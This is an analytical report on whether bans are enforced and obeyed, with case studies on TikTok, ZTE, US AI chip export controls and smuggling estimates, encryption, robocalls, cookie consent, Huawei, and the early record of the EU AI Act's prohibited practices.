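In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court greatly increased the potential awards by holding that a company breaks the law each time it scans a fingerprint without consent, not only the first time. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose employees used their fingerprints to see their pay records, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In August 2024 Illinois changed the law so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company.

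## Bans that governments suspended, traded away or redrew

Illinois narrowed its biometric ban after a court ruling made the penalties enormous. National governments have sometimes retreated much faster, even when the ban was clear and they knew who was breaking it. An official count would show few or no sanctions in these cases, as it would for robocallers nobody can find, but here the obstacle was political. The main examples are American, and they differ in why the government backed down and what it got in return.

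### TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act because it feared that China's government could use TikTok to collect data on Americans or influence what they watched. The Supreme Court explained in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) that, from 19 January 2025, companies in the United States could not lawfully distribute, maintain or update the app unless its American operation was free of Chinese control. The maximum fine was $5,000 per American user, and TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so an app store that ignored the ban could in theory owe $850 billion.

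The justices unanimously upheld the act two days before it took effect. On the evening of 18 January, TikTok shut down in the United States, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. The service returned within a day because President-elect Donald Trump promised that TikTok's suppliers would face no penalties.

On 20 January Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the act for 75 days. Lawfare notes that he cited his responsibility for national security, which was also Congress's reason for the ban. His order, *Application of Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (White House, 2025), directed the attorney general to send each supplier a letter stating that "there has been no violation of the statute". It also called any attempt by states or private parties to enforce the act an encroachment on the president's powers. That ruled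 out the kind of lawsuits that had made Illinois's biometric ban effective.

Apple and Google restored TikTok only on 13 February, after the attorney general wrote to them. They had good reason to be careful, because the government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty and a later administration might pursue them for what they did in 2025. Even a 0.1% chance of an $850 billion fine is an expected cost of $850 million. In April the Justice Department sent Apple another letter, assuring it that the company "has committed no violation of the Act".

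The act allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. Trump never used that procedure. Instead, the White House's *Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay* (2025) moved the deadline to June, and its *Further Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay* (2025) later moved it to 16 December. Another order in late September gave the parties until January 2026 to complete a deal.

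The deal closed on 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the ban took effect. TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture in which the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15%. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, kept 19.9%. That is just below the threshold in the act, which counts an app as foreign-controlled if owners from an adversary country hold 20% or more.

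It is less clear whether the deal satisfies the rest of the act. The act requires what the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) calls a "qualified divestiture", which rules out cooperation with the former owner on the algorithm that recommends videos. ByteDance licenses its algorithm to the joint venture, which retrains it on American data. But under the act the president decides whether a divestiture qualifies, and Trump had decided that this one did.

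The most obvious reason for the retreat was TikTok's popularity. Few politicians want to take away an app that half the population uses, and Trump believed it had helped him with young voters. The other reason was bargaining with China, which could block a sale because its export controls cover recommendation algorithms. In March 2025 Trump suggested he might lower tariffs in return for Chinese approval, and the two governments agreed on the outline of the deal during trade talks that September.

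### ZTE

The government did impose the sanction on ZTE, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, and it worked almost at once. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion for a long-running conspiracy to evade the American embargo on Iran, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018). The settlement included a suspended denial order, which would prohibit anyone from supplying ZTE with American goods or software. The bureau activated the order on 15 April 2018, after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible.

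The order covered even off-the-shelf components, and the law firm Wiley's *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018) describes it as a threat to the company's survival. The order also stopped suppliers from providing updates for phones and networks already in use, according to *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE*. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased. Meta, by comparison, never stopped its data transfers to the United States. ZTE depended on American suppliers, who stopped selling to it to protect their own export privileges, so the bureau didn't need to seize anything or win a case in China.

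Four days later Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, and that China had lost too many jobs. The next day he mentioned ZTE's large purchases from American companies and the trade deal he was negotiating with China. In June the Bureau of Industry and Security approved a new settlement. ZTE had to pay $1 billion within 60 days and put another $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the rules again. It had already paid more than $850 million in 2017, according to International Trade Insights' *Commerce Strikes Deal with Chinese Telecom Company ZTE with Largest Fine* (2018). ZTE also had to replace its board and, for ten years, accept a compliance team chosen by the bureau.

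The Commerce Department (2018) lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had deposited the money, and called the penalties the harshest ever in such a case. The Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but negotiators from the two houses removed the provision.

The new payment was about 6% of ZTE's revenue in 2017, close to the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act, and ZTE paid it within months. Unlike Meta, ZTE could not gain by waiting for an appeal, because it would have no suppliers until it paid.

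### Chip limits and the chips built to fit them

The US restrictions on selling AI chips to China are the closest existing equivalent to a technical red line, because they depend on measured performance. The first version, from October 2022, required a licence for chips that met two thresholds. One was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. The other was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, which matters when thousands of chips train a model together.

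Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. It therefore needed a licence. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it did the same to its newer H100 and called the result the H800.

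| Chip | Processing score | Chip-to-chip speed (GB/s) | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence required until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence required until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence required until April 2025 |
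| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licensing from January 2026 |

The H800's processing score was more than three times the rule's threshold, yet Nvidia could sell it freely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of its time.

Officials took a year to respond. In October 2023 they dropped the connection test, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more required a licence. They also added limits on weaker chips, based partly on "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring between 1,600 and 2,400 stayed outside the controls if its density was below 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

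Critics of bright lines predict this pattern, and Nvidia had a legal way around the rule for about 11 of the first 12 months. But the second line achieved more than the first. The H20 had only 15% of the H100's processing score, which made it a poor chip for training large models. It was still good at running them, because it read from its memory faster than the H100 did.

### Selling the exceptions

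In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Three months later the administration changed its mind. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump personally, and the commerce secretary linked the decision to a deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

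The payment was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids charging fees for licence applications. Trump nevertheless announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The administration then found a way to collect the money at the border, through a presidential proclamation that imposed a 25% duty on importing chips of this kind. Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan, but Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that they must undergo independent testing in the United States before export, so they incur the duty on their way to China.

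The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the new policy. It covers chips with a processing score below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold, and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which the bureau names as an example, scores about 20,900. Nvidia had designed chips in 2022 and 2023 to fit just under the government's limits, but in 2026 the government set a limit just above chips that already existed.

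The rule also became more like a standard, because officials now decide licence applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. Exporters must certify, among other things, that they will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to American customers.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips and received approval for more than 879,000, or about 26%, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). About 31% of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military, based on figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

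Fewer chips reached China than these numbers suggest, because China's government wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. In July a Commerce Department official testified that "very few" had shipped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them.

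By then American policy was tightening again. On 19 November new controls took effect on data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined processing score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Most exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence as well, after prosecutors traced smuggling routes through Southeast Asia.

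Congress may go further. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman endorsed several chip bills in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. That bill had not become law by 4 December.

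The November rule also formally ended controls that nobody had ever enforced. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, and to export the weights of some powerful AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw it for another 18 months. A list of American AI restrictions from that period would have included an unenforced limit on exporting model weights.

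### Encryption

The US government's attempt to limit encryption lasted much longer, and China had little to do with its end. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the State Department classified strong encryption as a munition, and companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

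The best-known violator was Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer who wrote the encryption program PGP and released it free in 1991. It soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had illegally exported a munition. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which people could legally take abroad and scan. The government dropped the investigation in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why, according to Phreak FM (2026).

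Of these cases, PGP best shows how a ban can be technically futile, because prosecuting Zimmermann could not have removed the program from foreign computers. By the early 1990s the controls were doing little to stop the spread of encryption, according to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The Cato Institute's *Four Pillars Down* argued the same year that technology had largely overtaken the regulation.

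The controls did bind American companies, though. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. In 2015, many years after the rule ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weaker encryption.

The US government tried to trade looser export controls on encryption for access to people's keys. Under key escrow, a government-certified third party would hold a copy of each key, but New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* reports that privacy, security and economic objections defeated the idea. In 1996 the Clinton administration eased controls on products with "key recovery", a similar feature, and in 1998 it largely dropped that condition for 56-bit products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. By then software companies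 and privacy groups were lobbying Congress together. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* recounts that five House committees had considered a bill to loosen the controls by the time the administration announced in September 1999 that it would loosen them itself.

The new regulations, issued in January 2000, allowed companies to export encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that industry saw them as a victory. CCIA (2000), a trade association, said the old controls had weakened electronic security. PGP had been available abroad for more than eight years by then, so lost sales probably mattered more to the government than the futility of the controls. But that futility weakened the argument for making American companies bear the cost.

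### Did the threat of enforcement buy anything?

Most of these bans constrained major companies before the government gave way. ZTE stopped operating, Apple and Google stopped offering TikTok for almost four weeks, Nvidia sold China much slower chips than it could have, and Netscape weakened its own product for foreign customers for years. Of these companies, only ZTE was fined for breaking the ban in question during that time. The AI Diffusion Rule was an exception, because it never bound any major company and the government gave way as soon as the rule became expensive.

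A more favourable reading is that the government used the threat of enforcement to win a concession. That counts as success only if the company gave up something it would otherwise have kept and the concession served the ban's purpose. The ZTE settlement meets both conditions reasonably well. ZTE would hardly have paid $1 billion and accepted outside monitors if it had still had suppliers, and the monitors were there to prevent more illegal exports. However, Trump settled partly to help his trade negotiations, so ZTE may have got better terms than its conduct deserved.

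ByteDance also gave up most of TikTok's American business, keeping less than a fifth, after saying it would not sell. The deal probably reduced Chinese control, but how much depends on the licensed algorithm, which outsiders can't easily check. In the encryption case, the government offered a trade but ended up lifting the limits without getting the general access to keys it wanted.

The chip payments are the weakest case. If H200s help China's military, Nvidia's payment of a 25% duty doesn't reduce that help. The duty on $2.4 billion of sales would be at most about $600 million, a small sum for a government that considers the chips a threat to national security. The conditions on customers and quantities do more to address that threat, but the government could have imposed them without charging anything.

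Trading bans away also weakens deterrence beyond the case at hand, because companies learn to expect waivers. The company in the earlier example faced an expected fine of €21 million for a banned practice worth €5 million a year. If it believes the government will waive four out of five such fines, the expected fine falls to €4.2 million and the practice becomes profitable. Apple's and Google's caution over TikTok suggests that a waiver may not fully reassure a company when the possible fine is enormous and a later government could revive it.

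The companies that obtained relief had leverage that small violators lacked, such as millions of users, large export revenues or the support of the Chinese government. Alan Hao Hsu, the broker in the Houston smuggling case, pleaded guilty to illegally exporting H200s and other chips. Less than two months later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

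## Field measurements of whether the banned conduct stopped

Fines, prosecutions and waivers show what governments did about a ban. A better test of whether people and companies comply is to measure the banned conduct directly, by counting calls, chips or website trackers without relying on enforcement records. Most such counts come from organisations with a product to sell or a cause to promote, and some depend more on assumptions than on data.

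### Robocalls

The best-known count of automated calls comes from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app. It records those placed to its millions of users and extrapolates to the whole US phone network, according to Enterprise Security Tech. YouMail gives its monthly totals without a margin of error, and people who install a call blocker may get more unwanted calls than others. The trend is probably more reliable than the totals, because any such bias should be similar from year to year.

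YouMail counted about 30 billion robocalls to Americans in 2017 and more than 58 billion in 2019, although the FCC imposed its $120 million fine in between. Volume fell to about 46 billion in 2020, when the pandemic closed many call centres. Since then it has stayed between roughly 50 and 55 billion a year, and Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* gives 52.8 billion for 2024 and 52.5 billion for 2025. The FCC imposed even larger fines of $225 million in 2021 and almost $300 million in 2023, but it rarely collected such fines.

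Robocall volume fell somewhat in early 2026. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) puts the year's volume about 13% below that of 2025. But ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that July's total of 4.35 billion was the highest in a year and about the same as in July 2025.

Many of these calls are legal. Telemarketing and suspected scams accounted for 2.13 billion calls in July, 49% of the total. The rest included appointment reminders and payment notices. Some of the telemarketing was presumably legal too, because the recipients had agreed to it.

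Lawful telemarketers responded differently to the Do Not Call Registry, which opened in 2003. In a Harris poll the following January, 92% of people who had registered said they were getting fewer telemarketing calls, and 25% said they had received none since. These answers rely on memory, but faulty memory can't easily explain such a large change. A company that sells windows or insurance under its own name is easy to find and sue, while a fraudulent caller hides his number and already risks prison for fraud, so banning the call adds little to deter him.

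Blocking had a clearer effect than fines. In July 2022 the FCC ordered phone companies to stop carrying calls from an operation that sold car warranties, and it later reported that those calls had fallen by 99%. A year after the order, the FCC fined the operation almost $300 million. But YouMail's count of robocalls nationwide rose from about 50 billion in 2022 to 55 billion in 2023, so calls from others more than replaced the blocked ones.

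Complaint counts make the robocall ban look more effective than call counts do. Do Not Call complaints to the FTC fell from about 7 million in fiscal 2017 to 2.6 million in fiscal 2025, while YouMail's annual robocall total rose by about 70%. Phones now silence many calls before anyone hears them, and some people have probably given up complaining.

### Smuggled AI chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips the way YouMail counts calls, so researchers build models from known cases. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The model ran many simulations with different guesses about the number of front companies and the size of their orders. At the median, smuggled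 chips would have supplied about 10% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised quantities implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), a newer estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.

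Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the smuggled chips alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, which gave 700,000.

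The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If 200,000 of the alleged chips arrived, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000, and 10% would imply 2 million. Two cases also make up nearly 90% of the alleged smuggling, measured by computing power. One is the Super Micro case, and the other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could locate only about 86,000.

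The second method uses many of CNAS's numbers, and so does a third estimate, of 452,000 H100-equivalents, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The agreement between the three estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro charges became public.

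Customs data offers a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, though countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. Purchasing records show much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates sanctions evasion, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Other purchases may be missing from the records because buyers have little reason to announce them.

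Smuggling seems to have increased. Epoch AI's median estimate rises from 169,000 smuggled chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, and their computing power roughly triples because smugglers moved to newer models. This is weak evidence about whether prosecution deters smugglers, because the first guilty pleas in the main American cases came only in October 2025. The US government had also restricted the H20 that April, which gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers.

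ChinaTalk compared smuggled chips with the other computing power available to Chinese companies:

| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Computing power rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
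| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, smuggling supplied about a sixth of the total. Epoch AI puts the share at about a third because it estimates more smuggling and leaves out rented computing power. A separate ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power Chinese AI companies would need for the work they do and also got 2.8 million, though its author concedes that both totals could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

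Many chips have therefore reached China despite the ban, but it still seems to have restricted supply. All the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 gave China about as much computing power as one American company, xAI, had at the time. Since 2022 only about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. Part of that difference would exist without the ban, because American companies spend far more on AI. The evidence from prices is mixed. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which suggests scarcity, but the *Financial Times* reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

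### Chips that Chinese-owned firms buy legally

Renting abroad, the largest source in ChinaTalk's table, was mostly legal. Chinese firms can also own companies outside China that buy the chips. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two such companies in November, after reporters examined corporate filings and court records.

The first, RiCloud AI, is a data-centre company in San Jose. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, reports that Nvidia made RiCloud a partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated and counted sales to it as domestic. RiCloud's parent company is headquartered in Shenzhen. RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for $120 million to a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky.

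The second company, Aivres, used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent. The United States blacklisted the parent in March 2023 but not Aivres, which has Nvidia's highest partner status. Aivres exported about $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to a *New York Times* analysis that CBS cited. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) reports that the buyers included Megaspeed and another cloud company that served Chinese customers such as Alibaba.

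American authorities have not accused RiCloud or its parent of breaking the law, and CBS did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing. The CBS investigation covers two companies, so it can't show how much of Nvidia's output reaches Chinese-owned firms this way. But it shows why a count of smuggled chips overstates what the export ban achieves. Catching every smuggler would not stop a Chinese-owned company from buying chips in California and using them there.

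Congress and the administration have begun to restrict access through rental. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to Asia Times, and the administration's controls have covered large overseas clusters since November.

### Cookies and the view from inside companies

EU law generally requires websites to get consent before using cookies they don't need to function. This is one of the clearer rules in privacy law, and software can test compliance from outside. For *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), Bouhoula and colleagues at ETH Zurich built a program that visited about 97,000 websites popular in the EU, refused cookies and checked what the sites did. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% apparently collected data anyway.

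The program has to infer what each cookie is for, so it makes some mistakes. But even if a third of the apparent breaches were false alarms, about 44% of these sites would still have broken the rule. Many may have done so through carelessness, since websites often load advertising and analytics code that their owners have never examined.

People who work on privacy inside companies also think that breaches are common. In noyb's *DPO survey* of more than 1,000 data protection professionals, published in January 2024, 74% said that an authority inspecting an average company that handles user data would find "relevant violations". A random sample of 1,000 would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but these respondents were volunteers, and people who respond to a campaign group's survey may be unusually critical of companies. They also have a professional interest in stricter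 enforcement, which tends to increase their budgets and influence.

The question covers the whole GDPR, including its vague standards, and a "relevant" violation could be anything from an incomplete record to the sale of health data. The 74% is a share of respondents, so it does not mean that 74% of companies break the law.

The answers about what changes behaviour are more useful, because respondents see how their own managers react. noyb reports that 67.4% said a fine against their own company would make its decision-makers favour compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other organisations. noyb campaigns for more fines, so it has an interest in this result. Still, the small difference between the two figures fits the evidence from American pollution and workplace-safety enforcement, where penalties also influenced firms that were not penalised.

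### Roaming charges, lawn darts and Huawei

Some bans stopped most of the conduct they covered. From 15 June 2017, the EU banned mobile operators from charging their customers extra for ordinary phone use in other EU countries. Prices changed almost at once, and the European Commission reported that travellers used more than five times as much mobile data in the first year as before. Operators could still set fair-use limits, and regulators let some keep small surcharges if they would otherwise lose too much money. The EU also capped what operators could charge one another, which made compliance cheaper.

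The ban on roaming charges evidently changed what at least three British networks did. It stopped applying to British operators at the end of 2020, and in 2022 EE, Vodafone and Three brought back charges for many customers. O2, the other main network, did not. Prices had already been falling, so operators might have dropped the charges without a ban, but the three networks' decision to bring them back suggests otherwise.

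Lawn darts were large, weighted darts with metal points that players threw at a target on the grass. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that they had sent about 6,100 people, most of them children, to emergency rooms over eight years, or roughly 760 a year. Since 1970, federal rules had banned selling them as toys but allowed their sale with warning labels. After a dart killed a seven-year-old girl in California in 1987, her father campaigned for a complete ban, which took effect in December 1988.

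The ban on lawn darts ended sales much more effectively than use. New darts disappeared from ordinary American shops, but old sets remained in people's garages. In 1997, after a dart seriously injured a boy in Indiana, the commission repeated its warning and asked people to destroy their darts. The commission does not appear to have published a regular count of injuries after the ban, so the size of the safety benefit is uncertain.

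The American government enforced its restrictions on Huawei through the company's suppliers. From 15 September 2020, chip factories anywhere in the world needed a licence to use American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which made Huawei's most advanced chips, stopped supplying them. In 2021, Huawei's revenue fell by 29% and its phone shipments were roughly 35 million, down from about 240 million in 2019. Part of the fall came from the sale of its Honor phone brand, but Huawei sold Honor because the restrictions had cut off its supply of parts.

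The effect weakened after about three years. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. Epoch AI reports that an examination of Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025 also found components from TSMC and South Korean memory. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts. About a third of the AI chips it was expected to make in 2026 still depended on foreign memory.

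Huawei is still far behind. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and at most 6% at the extremes of the estimate. SMIC's best manufacturing process fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Restrictions on chipmaking machines help to explain that gap, so it isn't all due to the 2020 ban. The restrictions have also helped Huawei in China, where, according to Epoch AI, it has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated performance.

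### Do visibility and few sellers explain the successes?

These three bans are well known partly because they worked, so they can't show how often bans succeed. But comparing them with the failures gives a rough test of two of the conditions that theory suggests.

| Ban | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who has to comply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roaming charges | Yes, on the bill | Licensed operators | Most charges ended |
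| Lawn darts | Yes, in shops | Manufacturers and retailers | New sales largely ended |
| Chips for Huawei | Partly | A few advanced chip factories | Supply collapsed, then partly recovered |
| AI chips for China | Rarely | One dominant designer, many resellers | Heavy smuggling, but restricted supply |
| Cookies without consent | Yes, with software | Millions of websites | Breaches remain common |
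| Robocalls | Yes, but the caller is hidden | Numerous callers, many of them anonymous | No lasting fall |

Being easy to detect is not enough by itself to stop banned conduct. People can detect unlawful cookies with the right software and hear robocalls on any phone, yet both remain common. An authority that can see a million breaches still has to choose a few hundred to pursue, but if only a few dozen established companies can commit the breach, it can check them all.

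A ban can be hard to enforce even when there are few original sellers, though. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, but anyone who buys a server can resell it, so the government has to watch every reseller as well. A phone company's customer can't resell its roaming service in the same way. Orders for custom-made chips are also harder to divert than finished servers, but parts that TSMC made for another Chinese company still ended up in Huawei's AI chips.

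The TikTok ban met both conditions, but they only make a ban cheaper to enforce, and the president chose not to enforce that one.

The Huawei case also suggests that the prediction that bans work best when the forgone gain is small should be applied to the companies that have to comply, which here were Huawei's suppliers. Huawei had strong reason to resist because advanced chips were central to its business, but its suppliers had much less to lose. TSMC, for example, got about 14% of its revenue from Huawei in 2019, but it soon sold the freed capacity to other customers, and its total revenue grew in both 2020 and 2021.

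## The first enforcement record of bans on AI uses

The European Union has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. By early December 2026, 22 months later, no authority appears to have fined anyone for breaking one of those bans, though authorities in Denmark and Italy have taken some steps short of a fine. By comparison, the first GDPR fines came within about seven months. In December 2026, a new ban on "nudification" tools also gave researchers a chance to measure compliance from the first day. Regulators have acted faster against AI products when they used older laws.

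### Ten banned practices

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen (2025), the Danish government's digital agency, lists the eight practices that Article 5 of the AI Act originally banned. The EU later added the last two practices in the table, and those bans apply from 2 December 2026.

| Banned practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to |
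| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Same condition |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour | Must lead to unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated bad treatment |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Must rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping faces from the web or CCTV for recognition databases | Must be untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses allowed |
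| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data | Some sorting of lawfully acquired data allowed |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Allowed for some searches, threats and serious crimes |
| Making intimate images of identifiable people without consent | Systems with adequate safeguards allowed |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Very narrow exceptions, such as for law enforcement |

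Several of these bans require a lot of judgment. An authority that suspects illegal manipulation has to assess how serious the harm is, much as it would under a standard. The bans on scraping faces and on inferring workers' emotions come closer to bright lines. The scraping ban describes Clearview's business fairly exactly, but no authority appears to have used it against the company.

Two of the bans mainly restrict the police, so a government may have to enforce them against itself. The Act lets each country decide whether, and by how much, its authorities can fine public bodies. In 2025 Hungary allowed its police to use facial recognition to identify people at prohibited events such as Budapest Pride, and digital rights groups argued that this broke the Act. A Hungarian authority would have had to challenge its own government to stop the practice.

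### When fines became possible

Under Article 113 of the EU AI Act, fines for banned practices were legally possible from August 2025, although official and trade sources disagree about whether the date was August 2025 or August 2026. Most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, but the bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the chapter on penalties from 2 August 2025, except for fines on providers of general-purpose AI models.

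The later date probably persists because the chapter on how authorities investigate AI systems did not apply until August 2026. For the first year, an authority needed investigative powers from national law. The Act also left each country to write its own penalty rules and name its own enforcers, so when a company could actually be fined varied by country.

| Country | Progress |
|---|---|
| Denmark | Passed its law in May 2025 and named three authorities |
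| Italy | Named authorities in autumn 2025, but the decree on their powers was still a draft in July 2026 |
| Germany | Gave the role to its network regulator in summer 2026 |
| Ireland | Set up its central AI Office in about July 2026 |
| Austria | Had named no authority by 2 December 2026 |

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. Denmark was the first to pass a law doing so, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation* (2025). Germany missed the deadline by about a year. Sixteen months after the deadline, Austria's Greens (Die Grünen), an opposition party, complained in *Schilling/Grüne* (2026) that the country still had no competent authority. These countries are too few to estimate how many of the 27 member states were ready.

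Naming an authority to enforce a ban may not be enough if national law has not yet given it the powers to do so. In July 2026, almost a year after fines became possible under the Act, Italy's data protection authority was still reviewing the government's proposed powers for the AI enforcers (Garante Privacy, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna*, 2026). A similar gap in Slovenian law delayed GDPR fines there until 2023.

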